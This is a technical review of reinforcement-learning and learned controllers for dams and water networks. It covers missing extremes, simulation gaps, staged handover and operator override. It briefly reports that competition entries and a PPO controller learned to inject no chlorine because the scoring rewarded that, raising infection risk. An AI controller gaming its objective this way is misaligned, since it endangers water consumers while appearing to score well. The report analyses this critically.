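The safest way to use recovered weights is to ask the people concerned about them. An analyst could show the Como operators the 0.94 weight and ask whether they had stopped caring about supply in the 1990s, or whether a new instruction, a repair or a series of wet years explains the releases. Their answers, unlike the raw weights, could safely go into the written objective. Preferences also shift, as Hayes and colleagues note, and a controller trained on one fixed reward then needs retraining. Weights learned from Como's record up to 1988 would have been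 out of date a year later. A utility that kept a set of policies with different trade-offs could switch policies instead of retraining.

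## Floods and droughts missing from the training data

A flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year has only a 26% chance of appearing in a 30-year record, because 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26. In a 51-year record, like the one for the Red River, the chance is 40%. Wang and colleagues trained their Bansagar policies on seven years of data, which had a 7% chance of including such a flood. Replaying a record repeatedly in a simulator gives a controller more practice but doesn't add any floods that the record lacks.

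A record that does include the flood can distort training in the other direction. A 100-year flood that occurs once in a 30-year record appears to have a 3.3% annual chance instead of 1%, so the controller will give it more than three times the correct weight. Long droughts are even harder to learn from, because 30 years contain only six separate five-year periods.

Human operators can also be unprepared for floods after a long drought. In the Karkheh basin in Iran, a decade of drought had led operators to keep reservoirs high before the severe floods of 2019. Zarei, Bozorg-Haddad and Loáiciga (2026), in *Machine learning and optimization applied to the assessment of flood hazard magnification*, replayed that year with an optimiser and a machine-learning forecast of inflow. The first monthly forecasts were far too low, so the optimiser also began by storing extra water, and it changed its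 plan only when the fourth forecast showed a flood coming. Even so, the operators did 65% worse than the optimiser on the study's measure of vulnerability to downstream damage.

### Why an extreme is missing

More data of the same kind helps with only one of the three possible reasons.

| Why the event is missing | What can supply it | What the remedy assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is too rare for a short record | Long synthetic inflow series, with extra practice on rare years | The record gives the right statistics |
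| It is larger than anything observed | Past floods scaled up, or a formula for the size of rare floods | Engineers can judge how large a flood is plausible |
| The climate has changed the odds | Inflows from climate scenarios | At least some scenarios resemble the real future |

If warming turns the 100-year flood into a 50-year flood, its chance of occurring in the next 30 years rises from 26% to 45%, an increase that even a perfect reconstruction of the past thousand years would not show.

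### Synthetic inflow series

Quinn and colleagues, and Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi, used closely related methods to generate extra years of inflow. These methods take the logarithm of each month's flow and calculate how many standard deviations it is above or below the average for that month. They then draw values at random from the record, mix them so that neighbouring months are as closely correlated as they were in the record, and convert the results back into flows.

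The mixing step can produce months wetter than any on record. Suppose the correlation between July and August is 0.6. The program then calculates

August = 0.6 × July + 0.8 × new random draw

If the highest value on record is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in both months, and the program draws it twice, the August value is 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.5. With a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale, that August has 49% more water than the wettest one observed.

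To generate daily flows, Quinn and colleagues' program picks a month from the record and scales its daily pattern to fit the synthetic monthly total. A synthetic month can therefore be wetter than any recorded one, but its storms always follow the timing of a recorded month. This is a serious limitation for floods. Koo attributes the severe damage below South Korean dams in 2020 mainly to unexpected heavy rains in quick succession. The Folsom series has monthly steps, which average out a flood lasting three days. It is also short, with a 19% chance that its 65 recorded and 100 synthetic years contain no 100-year flood.

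A longer synthetic series doesn't help if the original record is unrepresentative, because a generator fitted to 51 unusually calm years will produce thousands of calm years.

Training on many different flow series reduces overfitting. *Bootstrap aggregation and cross-validation methods to reduce overfitting in reservoir policy search* resampled daily flows at Folsom, guided by reconstructed inflows from before measurements began. It then used separate validation data to choose among policies, or combined several policies into one. Some of these methods improved the trade-off between water supply and flood risk on new inflows, without extra computing.

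### Extra practice on rare years

In a realistic series, 99 years out of 100 teach the controller nothing about the 100-year flood. A designer can make such years 20% of the training data instead of 1%, and then correct for the change by multiplying each year's result by

weight = real frequency / training frequency

Flood years get a weight of 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05, and other years get 0.99 / 0.80 = 1.24. Floods keep the same influence on the average, because 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, but the standard deviation of the flood loss in a single year falls from ten times its average to twice. The program therefore needs only about one twenty-fifth as many simulated years for the same precision. The weights are easy to calculate because the weather doesn't depend on what the controller does.

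The designer still has to know how often such a flood really occurs. If its true chance is 2% a year, these weights give it half the influence it should have. Without the weights, the controller would learn as if such a flood came every five years, and it would keep the reservoir too low.

Extra weight can also reflect importance rather than rarity. *Probabilistic Seasonal Streamflow Forecasting Across California's Snow-Fed Basins through Agentic Discovery* (2026) gives the snowmelt months of April to July a weight of 2 and other months 0.5 when training its forecasting models, to favour accuracy in the months that matter most to water managers.

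A planner who distrusts the odds can build that distrust into the optimisation. *InFlow* (2026), a method for seasonal energy storage based on dynamic programming, plans for odds that an imaginary opponent has shifted towards the expensive outcomes:

new odds ∝ old odds × exp(θ × cost)

where θ sets how far the opponent can go. If a dry season has a 10% chance and costs 10, a normal season costs nothing, and θ is 0.1, the planner acts as if the dry season had a 23% chance. A test on 3,000 new inflow series showed the expected exchange of average performance for better results in the worst cases. However, an event with zero probability in the model still has zero probability after the shift. The method protects against wrong odds but not against missing floods, and its developers have yet to calibrate it to a working reservoir.

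### The Red River in a different climate

In their 2018 study, Quinn and colleagues tested how policies designed for a stable climate perform when the climate changes. They optimised policies for the four Red River dams on 1,000 synthetic years based on the climate of 1960 to 2010, using the repaired flood objective. They then tested the policies in 1,000 scenarios with different average flows, year-to-year variation, monsoon strength and timing, evaporation, and water demand.

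A policy passed in a world if it met three standards. The 100-year flood had to stay below the top of Hanoi's dikes, hydropower in a 1-in-100 bad year had to average at least 25 gigawatt-hours a day, and the worst daily water shortage in a 1-in-100 bad year had to stay under 350 cubic metres per second. The policies met all three in only about 10% to 30% of the worlds. Some of the worlds are very unlikely, so these percentages don't estimate how often the policies would fail.

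The policy that was most robust for hydropower met its standard in nearly all the worlds, but even the policy most robust against floods only just protected Hanoi in the present climate. With any increase in average flow, variation between years or monsoon strength, the flood policy's estimated chance of success fell below 95% in the researchers' statistical model.

Part of the difference arises because wetter conditions increase hydropower but threaten dikes, and part comes from the standards. Quinn and colleagues counted hydropower as safe where it had a 50% chance of success, and they set the power standard as much as 5 gigawatt-hours a day below what the worst policy achieved in the present climate. They reasoned that Vietnam can replace lost power, while overtopped dikes could be catastrophic for Hanoi. These priorities are sensible, but they gave hydropower far more room to decline.

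The three changes in climate also produce different floods. A higher average flow keeps the river high throughout the monsoon, a stronger monsoon brings short, sharp peaks, and more variation between years produces floods somewhere between the two. Together, the three changes cause floods that are both severe and long. A test that only raised the average flow would have missed some of this danger.

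The researchers scaled the logarithm of the flow, so the changes are larger than they sound. A 5% increase turns a monthly flow of 2,000 cubic metres per second into about 2,900. Even so, when they ran projections from 34 climate models through a model of the river, many left the safe range during this century. The projections differed on whether average flow would rise, but more of the models showed an increase in year-to-year variation than a decrease.

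Quinn and colleagues suggest monitoring these factors and optimising the policies again when conditions approach the edge of the safe range. But some changes would be slow to detect. With thirty years of data, we can estimate the variation between years only to within about 13%, so a 10% increase would be hard to tell from chance. Their other suggestion is to consider optimising again now for a range of possible climates, which doesn't require detecting the change first.

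### Training on climate scenarios

Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2021), in *How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness*, tried this for three large reservoirs in northern California, again with policy search. They trained on 50 climate projections for 2070 to 2100 and tested on 47 others. Average river flow in the projections ranged from about half to one and a half times its historical value, and all had less snow.

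Policies trained on either dry or wet scenarios did worse when tested on the other kind. Adding dry scenarios to a wet training set also reduced performance in wet tests, so more varied training data does not always improve a policy.

The most useful scenarios had a high "baseline regret", which is the gap between how well today's rules perform and how well a policy designed with full knowledge of that future would. Training on 13 of these did no worse than training on all 50, and took about 40% of the computing time. Cohen and colleagues think this is probably because these scenarios vary more from year to year. The resulting policies hedged within the year by holding back water in early summer to make up for the lost snow.

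Some test scenarios came from the same climate models as the training scenarios, so they were not completely new. Cohen and colleagues also warn that a policy can still overfit to the few extremes in its training scenarios, and that these extremes may be due more to chance than to climate change.

### Tests on extremes that training left out

A policy can pass a test on ten unseen years because nothing unusual happened in them, so designers need to choose test periods that include extremes. The Californian streamflow study, for example, validated its forecasts on 2011 to 2014, when a severe drought developed, on 2015 to 2017, when conditions swung from drought to very wet, and on 2019 to 2020. Each time, it trained only on earlier years.

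When no record contains a large enough flood, researchers can scale up a smaller one. CW3E, a weather and water research centre at the University of California, San Diego, tested operating policies this way for Lake Oroville in California in *Comparing the Robustness of Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies under Forecast Uncertainty* (2026). The researchers enlarged the floods of 1986, 1997, 2006 and 2017 to the size of 100-, 200- and 300-year floods and calculated how much empty space each policy would have needed. They also generated 100 alternative sets of forecasts, because a policy may succeed only with the particular forecasts that were issued.

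Taylor and colleagues found that model predictive control did well with the original forecasts, but its results varied widely with alternative forecasts. The most robust policy was trained on synthetic forecasts and released water according to an optimised limit on flood risk. Leaving the largest historical flood out of training did no harm, as long as the objective put enough emphasis on avoiding floods. In many cases, that emphasis affected the result more than the type of policy did. This is encouraging evidence about unseen floods, although none of the three policies was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

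Scaling keeps the shape of the original storm, so the four floods gave different results even when all were scaled to the same 200-year size. Brodeur and colleagues (2024) found in *Synthetic Forecast Ensembles for Evaluating Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* that synthetic forecasts exposed important ways a policy could fail, but did not fully reproduce how the policy behaved with real forecasts.

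Fewer studies have tested reinforcement learning on unseen extremes. At Coralville, the policy that Tofighi and colleagues trained on altered versions of the 2008 flood also reduced damage in the 2013 flood. With additional fine-tuning, it nearly matched a policy designed for the 2013 flood. Operators could do this fine-tuning only if they had a good forecast of the flood.

*Nested algorithms for optimal reservoir operation* (2016) tested a reinforcement learning policy on the years 1994 to 2004. In the dry years, the policy let the reservoir fall well below its minimum level. A plan calculated with all inflows known in advance barely went below the minimum, so most of the violation was avoidable in principle. But stochastic dynamic programming failed in the same way. Both methods had produced a single yearly policy for wet, average and dry years alike, so the policy's structure probably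 contributed more to the failure than the learning did. The learned policy came closest to the plan with known inflows after 80,000 to 160,000 practice runs and got somewhat worse with more training.

### Two learned controllers at Daecheong

How a learned controller fails in unfamiliar conditions depends on which decisions it makes. *Flood control of reservoir systems* (Koo, Moradvandi and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs for a learned controller at Daecheong Reservoir in South Korea. Both imitate a form of predictive control that searches every hour for the best weights on three objectives: a low peak release, a safe water level and few changes to the release schedule. The search takes more than eight minutes, while the learned controllers take less than a second. Neither uses reinforcement learning, but designers of a reinforcement learning policy would face the same choice.

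In the direct design, a neural network takes the state of the reservoir as input and outputs the releases for the next few hours. In the other design, a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, sets only the three weights. A linear optimiser then plans the releases within written limits. This project is separate from Koo's CVaR controller for the same reservoir.

The data covered 28 floods between 1997 and 2020. Koo and colleagues used 22 for training, three for validation and three for testing, and ran each flood with 11 starting levels and five uncertain forecasts. These are the averages for the test floods:

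| Controller | Peak release (m³/s) | Peak level (m) | Changes to the schedule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow original | 4,137 | 78.27 | 49 |
| Direct network | 4,167 | 78.09 | 927 |
| Learned weights with optimiser | 4,650 | 79.61 | 24 |

The direct network matched the original's peaks closely but changed the schedule almost 19 times as often. Training penalised its squared error, which small fluctuations barely increase. Frequent changes matter because the dam's operators have to share each new schedule with other flood-control organisations. The weight-chooser made few changes but often reacted late. In a flood with three peaks, its highest release was 4,570 cubic metres per second, compared with 1,899 for the original, and the water came within about 10 centimetres of the 80-metre flood level.

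The researchers then started one of the test floods with the reservoir at 75.0 metres. The lowest level in the training data was 75.95.

| Controller | Lowest release (m³/s) | Peak release (m³/s) | Peak level (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow original | 52 | 5,202 | 78.51 |
| Direct network | −844 | 5,473 | 78.41 |
| Learned weights with optimiser | 52 | 3,905 | 79.90 |

A release of −844 would require the river to flow back into the reservoir. The network had learned to release less when the water was below its target range, and nothing in it enforced the minimum release of 52. The low water level that caused this was quite ordinary, as one of the historical floods began with the reservoir at 72.2 metres. Koo and colleagues trained the network on a narrow range around 76.5 metres because they expected better control to make such low levels unnecessary.

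Keeping the optimiser helps because the learned part can only influence which permitted plan the optimiser picks. Poor weights may produce a poor plan, but not one with a negative release. The optimiser also solves the problem again each hour from the measured water level, so it can partly correct an earlier mistake.

Koo and colleagues say that the optimiser can guarantee no violations even in unseen cases, but their own results contradict this. When they ran the same optimiser with three sets of fixed weights on the three test floods, three of the nine combinations violated a limit. The optimiser looks only six hours ahead, so it can choose a plan that stays within the limits for those six hours but makes a later violation unavoidable.

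The two largest floods in this test peaked at around 5,000 cubic metres per second or more, about the size of a five-year flood there, while a 200-year flood reaches almost 10,700. The comparison is good evidence about unfamiliar starting levels but provides little evidence about extreme floods.

*Learning-based hierarchical control of water reservoir systems* (2020) gives some further support for keeping an optimiser. It placed an optimiser above an inner controller learned from data for 1962 to 1969. On inflows from 2007 and 2008, the combination generated more hydropower and had less excess water than a policy from stochastic dynamic programming.

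### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

Koo and colleagues suggest switching to default weights, chosen by experienced operators, when the reservoir is in a state outside the training data. The simplest way to detect such a state is to compare each measurement with its range in training. At Daecheong, this check would have flagged the starting water level of 75.0 metres before the first release.

Checking each variable's range separately misses unfamiliar combinations. Suppose the small reservoir's training data include storage up to 90 and weekly inflows up to 60, but never storage above 80 together with an inflow above 40. A week with 85 in storage and an inflow of 50 would pass both checks. Measuring the distance to the nearest training example would catch it. Operators can also train several networks separately and treat differences between their outputs as a warning, although networks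 trained on the same record can all give the same wrong answer.

After a warning, control can pass to a rule curve, an optimiser with cautious settings or a person. There may be little time for this, since a 200-year flood at Daecheong could fill the space reserved for floods in about six and a half hours. The check should therefore cover forecasts as well as current measurements.

The most damaging decision may also come before anything looks unusual. The Karkheh operators filled their reservoirs during a long run of dry years, and a high lake would not have been unusual in the data of a controller trained on those years. A firm cap on storage in the flood season, such as the 61 units calculated for the small reservoir, works even if nobody recognises the danger in time.

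## Differences between the simulator and the real plant

A simulator can be inaccurate on ordinary days as well as during rare floods, because its pipes, gates and gauges never match the real ones exactly. Any such difference is a simulation gap, and a controller trained in the simulator operates the real plant as if the difference did not exist.

### Errors in the model of a network

Pipes get rougher with age, and rough pipes lose more pressure. In a formula that many network models use, the loss is proportional to (flow / C)^1.85, where C measures how smooth the pipe is. Suppose the model assumes C = 130 and predicts that water loses 10 metres of pressure on the way to a hilltop junction and arrives with 20 metres left. If corrosion has lowered C to 100, the real loss at the same flow is 16.3 metres and the junction gets 13.7 metres, just under a minimum of 20 psi (14 metres).

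A valve that someone closed for a repair and forgot to reopen is harder to find. If one of two identical parallel pipes is shut, the other carries twice its normal flow and loses 3.6 times as much pressure. An engineer who thinks both are open can reproduce that loss exactly by halving C for both pipes. The model's pressures are then right at every flow, but its water moves through the pipes at half the real speed, so it wrongly predicts how much chlorine remains when the water arrives.

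A model can also misrepresent leaks by treating them as a fixed demand, when they actually grow with pressure. Val Ledesma's dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks*, cites estimates that leaks make up 50% to 95% of the water that utilities supply but never bill. Most of the rest is theft and faulty meters. If leakage grows in proportion to pressure, raising the night-time pressure from 40 to 50 metres to fill tanks on cheap electricity increases it by 25%, and the model misses that increase.

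Demand is uncertain because utilities usually estimate it from bills, without live readings for each customer. Pumps also wear, and one whose efficiency has fallen from 80% to 70% uses 14% more electricity for the same work. If it also delivers 5% less than its rated 800 cubic metres an hour, a six-hour night fill ends 240 cubic metres short.

### Errors in the model of a dam

Operators set a gate's opening, and a formula converts the opening into a flow:

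release = C × width × opening × √(2gh)

Here g is 9.81, h is the depth of water above the opening, and C is a coefficient that engineers measure. For a gate 10 metres wide, open by 1 metre under 15 metres of water, C = 0.60 gives 103 cubic metres per second and C = 0.65 gives 112. At the small reservoir from the earlier examples, a gate that passes 8% too much turns the largest safe release of 20 into 21.6, which damages the river. A gate that passes 8% too little releases 18.4, so the highest storage from which the reservoir can absorb a flood of 60 falls from 61 to 59.4.

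The inflow record can mask gate errors, because operators often calculate inflow from the release and the change in storage. Suppose 12 units flow in, the operator sets a release of 10, and the gate passes 11. Ignoring evaporation, storage rises by 1, so the operator records an inflow of 11. A simulator that uses this record also predicts a rise of 1, so it appears accurate. Its errors in inflow and release cancel only while the releases stay the same. If a new policy sets a release of 20 with the same inflow, the gate passes 22 and storage falls by 10, but the simulator predicts a fall of 9.

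Waves usually travel faster as a river fills, until it spreads over its floodplain. A wave reaches a town 30 kilometres downstream in 5.6 hours at 1.5 metres per second, but in 3.3 hours at 2.5 metres per second. A policy trained in a simulator with a fixed delay might hold back a release to avoid a tributary's peak and still mistime it by two hours.

Small errors in level readings become large errors in calculated flow. On a lake of 50 square kilometres, an error of 2 centimetres from wind or a drifting gauge is a million cubic metres, which would appear in an hourly balance as an extra inflow of 278 cubic metres per second. Delays also cause errors. If the lake is rising by 30 centimetres an hour and the reading is an hour old, the lake has 30 centimetres less room than the reading indicates. The upper reservoir at Taum Sauk in Missouri overtopped in 2005 while its gauges read too low.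 Machinery can fail too, as when a gate at Cleveland Dam near Vancouver opened unexpectedly in 2020.

### A tank gauge that reads 30 centimetres high

In the pumping plant that Donâncio and colleagues describe, the bottoms of the tanks are 47 metres above the pumps. The pumps must lift water 54 metres when a tank holds 7 metres of water, but only 50 metres when it holds 3 metres, which takes about 7% less energy. Training a controller to save electricity therefore rewards it for keeping the tanks near their 3-metre minimum, where a small gauge error can lead to a violation.

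Suppose the gauge reads 0.3 metres high and the controller holds the reading at 3.1 metres. The real level is 2.8 metres, below the limit, and it can stay there for months without a recorded violation. The tanks hold 1,600 cubic metres per metre of depth, so 480 cubic metres of the supposed reserve don't exist. A shield that relies on the same gauge would approve every action. Comparing the level with the flows in and out wouldn't reveal the error, because a constant error cancels out when one reading is subtracted from the next, so someone has to check the level by another method.

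Operators who never let the reading fall below 5 metres could have worked with this gauge for years without harm. Raising the controller's limit to 3.5 metres would restore most of that protection and use about 1% more energy.

Optimisation also amplifies the effect of model errors in another way, even far from any limit. Suppose 100 pumping schedules would each really cost €1,000, and the simulator's cost estimates are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of €20. The lowest estimate will be about €950. A utility that chooses that schedule will expect a 5% saving that doesn't exist, because the search has selected the largest underestimate. The more schedules it searches, the larger this false saving becomes.

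Most of the data come from the conditions in which operators normally run the plant, so a model fits best there. An optimiser tends to move outside those conditions, where the model fits less well.

### Calibration and digital twins

Engineers calibrate a model by adjusting its uncertain numbers until it reproduces measurements. A digital twin is a simulator that they keep calibrated to the plant with live data. It needs enough sensors and people to maintain it. According to Val Ledesma, a main reason small utilities don't use advanced control is the cost of qualified staff to build and maintain models.

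Updating the controller during operation also requires varied data. In one of Val Ledesma's simulations, the water level and flows had settled after five days, and the measurements no longer contained enough information to estimate the controller's parameters. The remedy was to stop updating them until conditions changed. Calibrating the simulator has the same problem. A utility that follows one schedule every day learns little about how its network behaves under any other, so it may have to run tests, such as opening a hydrant or switching to a different pump for an hour.

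Many simulators used for training are now neural networks that imitate a slower simulator. This adds the network's errors in imitating that simulator to the existing differences between the simulator and the real plant. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (Monsia, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes a network built to imitate EPANET's chlorine levels. In early versions, the squared error of a forecast 250 minutes ahead was six times that of a forecast 25 minutes ahead. Training the network on its own multi-step forecasts reduced the ratio to 1.3.

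They then repeatedly developed controllers on the neural network, ran the best ones in EPANET, and retrained the neural network on the results. This handles the problem of optimisers leaving the region with data well, because each round collects data from the regions the new controllers reached. On a real water network, though, each round would involve running a partly tested controller on a system that supplies customers.

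After retraining, the network's chlorine predictions were much smoother than EPANET's. Monsia and colleagues welcome this because it encouraged controllers to inject chlorine evenly. However, a simulator that flattens chlorine peaks will make a controller look safer than it is, because those peaks are what an upper limit on chlorine restricts.

### Training on many versions of the plant

If engineers don't know the true pipe roughness or gauge error, they can vary these values at random between training episodes so that the policy can't rely on the quirks of one model. Suppose each episode draws a gauge error uniformly between −0.3 and +0.3 metres. A policy that holds the reading at 3.1 metres will let the true level fall below the 3-metre minimum in a third of the episodes, and a strong enough penalty will push the policy to hold the reading closer to 3.3. The penalty has to be based on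 the true level, which is available in the simulator, and not on the reading.

The designer has to choose ranges wide enough to include the real plant, but if they are too wide, the policy wastes energy guarding against conditions that never occur. Randomising also covers only the errors that someone thought to include, and a closed valve is easy to overlook.

Hajgató and colleagues used an early form of this in 2020, randomizing the demands but keeping the rest of the network the same. Newer software makes it easy to vary much more. *A Toolbox for Supporting Research on AI in Water Distribution Networks* (2024) presents EPyT-Flow, which includes 11 types of uncertainty for pipe length, diameter and roughness, chemical reaction rates and sensor noise.

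The *1st AI for Drinking Water Chlorination Challenge @ IJCAI-2025* (WaterFutures, 2025), a competition at an artificial intelligence conference, tested controllers under varied parameters. Entrants had to control chlorine in a simulated network during wastewater contamination. Their controllers set injections at five points, using 17 chlorine sensors and two flow sensors. Entrants had ten six-day scenarios and one year-long scenario to train on. The organisers scored them on a secret year with slightly different demands and organic matter and new contamination events. They call this test "a proxy for evaluating the sim-to-real gap". Lower numbers are better in every column.

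| Entry | Chlorine used | Violations of chlorine limits | Infection risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team 1 | 31.0 million | 0.103 | 6.66 |
| Team 3 | 19.1 million | 0.150 | 8.07 |
| Team 5 | 0.2 million | 0.171 | 9.08 |
| Teams 2 and 4 | 0 | 0.171 | 9.09 |

Two of the five scored entries injected no chlorine at all, and a third injected almost none. Injecting none earns a perfect score on two of the five measures, cost and smoothness, so it is an easy policy for a learning program to settle on. When Monsia and colleagues trained PPO on the competition's data, its injections also shrank to almost zero, and its infection risk was identical to that of a tiny constant dose. Their best evolved controller cut that risk by 30% but had four times PPO's score for violations of the chlorine limits.

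The test is a weak proxy for performance on a real plant. The secret year used the same network, sensors and simulator, so it measures whether a policy copes with new demands and contamination, but not how it would handle a forgotten valve or a drifting sensor. The entries mostly struggled even in simulation.

### Learning from operators' logs

A program can also learn from records of what human operators did, which removes the need for live experiments and, in principle, for the simulator. However, these records lack the actions that operators avoided.

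Suppose the tank is at 3.2 metres at six in the morning, just before the daily peak, and the log shows that operators always had a pump running in this situation. Q-learning still needs a value for switching the pumps off, so the neural network estimates one from other situations, where switching off saved energy. If that estimate is 55 and the well-supported value of pumping is 50, the program switches the pumps off. Trying this in a simulator would soon expose the mistake, but the log can't expose it because the operators never tried it.

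Donâncio and colleagues' testbed can be used to study this, since it contains a simulator and three years of one-minute records from a plant that people ran by hand. *Safety through Intrinsically Motivated Imitation Learning* (Donâncio and Vercouter, 2022) reports that the plant supplies about 120,000 people in Worms, Germany. Each minute, the controller runs one pump or none. Like the operators, it has to keep the 3-metre reserve and refresh the water daily. It also has to limit electricity use, spread the work among the pumps and avoid frequent switching. The plant has no water-quality sensors, so as a proxy the reward includes a bonus when the level first drops below 6 metres.

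Donâncio and Vercouter handle the missing actions by keeping their program close to what the log contains. For each situation, the program finds the most similar ones in the log and takes the action that operators chose most often. It also receives a small bonus for reaching levels and times that are common in the log. A version of DQN then learns from these choices in the simulator. They report that the resulting policies scored better than both the operators and methods trained only on logs, and were competitive with real operation on electricity, pump use and tank levels.

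The higher score is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers wrote the reward and the operators had never seen it. The comparison on electricity and tank levels is more useful. A program that imitates the operators by copying their most common action is also unlikely to find a good schedule that they never tried.

The simulator calculates each pump's flow from the pump's characteristics, the tank level and the demand, and hydraulic specialists validated it. But Donâncio and colleagues explain that its electricity figures differ from the measured ones because it leaves out pump efficiency. At a lift of 50 metres, moving 1,000 cubic metres an hour takes 136 kilowatts in the simulator, while a real pump would draw 170 kilowatts at 80% efficiency and 210 at 65%. A controller trained on the simulator's figures can't distinguish between these two pumps, although choosing the most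 efficient pump is one of its tasks.

The two papers also describe the tanks differently. One says they have identical dimensions and can be treated as a single tank of 16,000 cubic metres. The other says their capacities differ and that the second tank's level hardly moves. If only half of that volume rises and falls, a shortfall of 400 cubic metres lowers the water by 50 centimetres instead of 25.

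### Autodesk's warm start from past schedules

A warm start begins with a controller or schedule that already works, which the learned part then changes gradually. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) describes a warm-start system that Autodesk, a software company, built for a utility with six tanks, six pump and valve stations and 18 demand zones. The team first trained PPO controllers in a machine-learning simulator, using operating data from 2019 to 2023, and tested them on 330 days from the record.

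| | Total distance outside tank limits | Violations | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operators | 51,475 | 9,493 | – |
| Trained on tank limits only | 5,314 | 661 | 1.1% higher |
| Trained on limits and cost | 5,974 | 1,192 | 0.2% lower |

The operators' results were measured and the controllers' were simulated, so some of the improvement could be simulation error. Running the operators' recorded actions through the same simulator, as Campo Carrera and Udias did at Baba, would have shown how much. The operators broke the limits about 5% of the time, if the count covers every tank at every 15-minute step, so they may have treated the limits as preferences.

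The controllers changed settings every 15 minutes, which the team considered too disruptive for real pumps. In 40 further tests that allowed a change only every two hours, the controllers reduced violations by 60% instead of 80%.

The hybrid version searches the records for the day most like the present one in tank levels and forecast demand, copies that day's schedule and simulates the result. If a simulated tank level goes outside its limits, the learned controller takes over for part of the day. The best-balanced version switched to the learned controller when the violation began and calculated when to switch back. It reduced simulated violations by 23% while the learned controller was in charge and by 15% afterwards. Switching earlier reduced violations by 29% during the learned controller's period but by only 10% afterwards.

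Keeping most of a schedule that operators have already used is a sensible precaution, but the learned controller may be changing parts that already worked. The paper attributes some of the simulated violations to errors that build up in the simulator over the day. If the old schedule does not cause those violations on the real network, the controller's corrections are unnecessary and could create problems there.

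*Revolutionizing Water Management* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a company article, reports average savings of about 4.5% for 2020 on a simplified version of the network, which it identifies as Anglian's. The simplified version merges all the tanks into one, which removes real limits because one full tank and one empty tank look the same as two half-full ones. The 0.2% from the detailed model is the better guide to real savings, although the tests differed in other ways too.

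Patel and colleagues say that the system compares its schedules with the baseline and recommends the best. If it makes that comparison in the same simulator, it will tend to pick schedules whose performance the simulator overestimates.

### Simulated against measured performance

Published comparisons of a learned water controller's simulated and measured performance are very hard to find. Even Salaorni and colleagues, whose test problems are meant to represent real-world tasks, simulate their water network in EPANET. The clearest comparison is Val Ledesma's work at Aalborg, which was done in a laboratory.

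The rig imitates part of the water network of Bjerringbro, a small Danish town, with real pumps, valves, sensors and narrow pipes, and uses compressed air to reproduce differences in height. In simulation, the controller started from an arbitrary policy, and the tank drained to its minimum during the first 15 days before the controller improved. Val Ledesma therefore started the laboratory run from the policy learned in simulation. The run lasted about ten hours, with a decision every minute. The tank level first swung between its limit and its target, then settled around the target, and the policy changed only slightly.

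This is evidence that a policy can still work when moved to physical equipment, and that a warm start avoids the worst control errors that learning would otherwise cause on the plant. But the test was an easy one, because the rig had only one tank and two groups of consumers, and the controller was a simple linear rule. Val Ledesma warns that non-linear pumps and valves and communication delays would limit the controller in a real network.

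Commercial systems have gone further, but with less published evidence. RLCore (2026), a company founded in 2024, says that municipal, wastewater and industrial plants use its product, which runs on top of the existing controls and keeps learning during operation. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a warm-up phase that uses the plant's historical data, so the system indirectly learns from the operators' past choices. A utility would have to publish both its predicted and its measured savings to show how large the simulation gap is.

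### Parallel running and staged handover

While a learned controller runs on live data without controlling the pumps, engineers can also test the simulator. They feed it the operators' actual pump settings and compare the predicted tank levels with the measured ones.

Parallel running provides little evidence about the consequences of the controller's decisions, because the operators still control the plant. Suppose the controller would let a tank fall 10 centimetres further every hour than the operators do. Each hour the controller receives the level that the operators maintained, so each proposal looks harmless. If it controlled the plant, the tank would be 1.2 metres lower after 12 hours than under the operators.

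The next stage is to give the program real control where mistakes do little harm. Amii's *ISL Adapt* describes reinforcement learning in a physical pilot plant for water treatment. The plant's program experiments with chemicals, doses and membrane cleaning, and the treated water goes to the sewer instead of to customers. A utility could start with one pumping station, a narrow range of settings and hours when staff are present, and expand each only after the measured levels have matched the predictions. Every release from a dam reaches the river, but the dam's owner can begin with small adjustments in the dry season.

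Small energy savings take a long time to measure. Suppose a utility alternates days between the old and new controllers, and its energy use per cubic metre varies by 10% from day to day for other reasons. Detecting a 5% saving with reasonable confidence takes about 32 days under each controller, and detecting a 1% saving takes about 800. Confirming a 0.2% saving, like the one in Autodesk's simulations, would take more than a century this way.

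## When an operator can take back control

Each stage of a handover gives a program more authority, so a utility needs to know at every stage whether its staff could still stop it. To override the controller, which means replacing its action with another, an operator needs both the right and the practical means. Two accidents at conventionally automated dams show that operators can clearly have the right to intervene but lack the means.

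### Degrees of authority

| Degree | The operator's part | If the operator does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system advises | Decides, then sets the gate or pump | Nothing moves |
| It acts after approval | Accepts or rejects each proposal | Nothing moves |
| It acts unless stopped | Watches and can step in | The action goes ahead |
| It acts and cannot be stopped in time | Finds out too late | The action goes ahead |

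Designers rarely choose the fourth degree, but a system they meant to be stoppable ends up there when harm arrives faster than staff can respond. A controller can also have different degrees for different actions, for example if it advises on seasonal storage but sets pump speeds directly.

The first two degrees are not always safer, because the gates stay shut if a lake is rising and nobody answers a request to open them.

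*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cyber-security agency CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries, covers AI, including reinforcement learning, in the computers that control physical equipment. This voluntary guidance advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to make sure that every AI-enabled process can revert to conventional automation or manual control. It warns that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them, so a human in the loop is a safeguard only if problems develop slowly enough for that person to notice and intervene.

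### What an override needs

The right to override comes from manuals, contracts and law. The ability depends on five things: a correct alarm, enough time, information that doesn't come through the controller's own sensors, a manual control that works, and an operator who has practised using it. The timing condition is

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is done

The five conditions look very different for a gate that moves within minutes and for a release plan that covers a season.

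| Condition | Gate that moves within minutes | Seasonal release plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct alarm | Must sound within seconds | No single day looks alarming |
| Enough time | Often too little | Weeks, but corrections are slow |
| Independent information | A camera or a river gauge | A second forecast, a snow survey |
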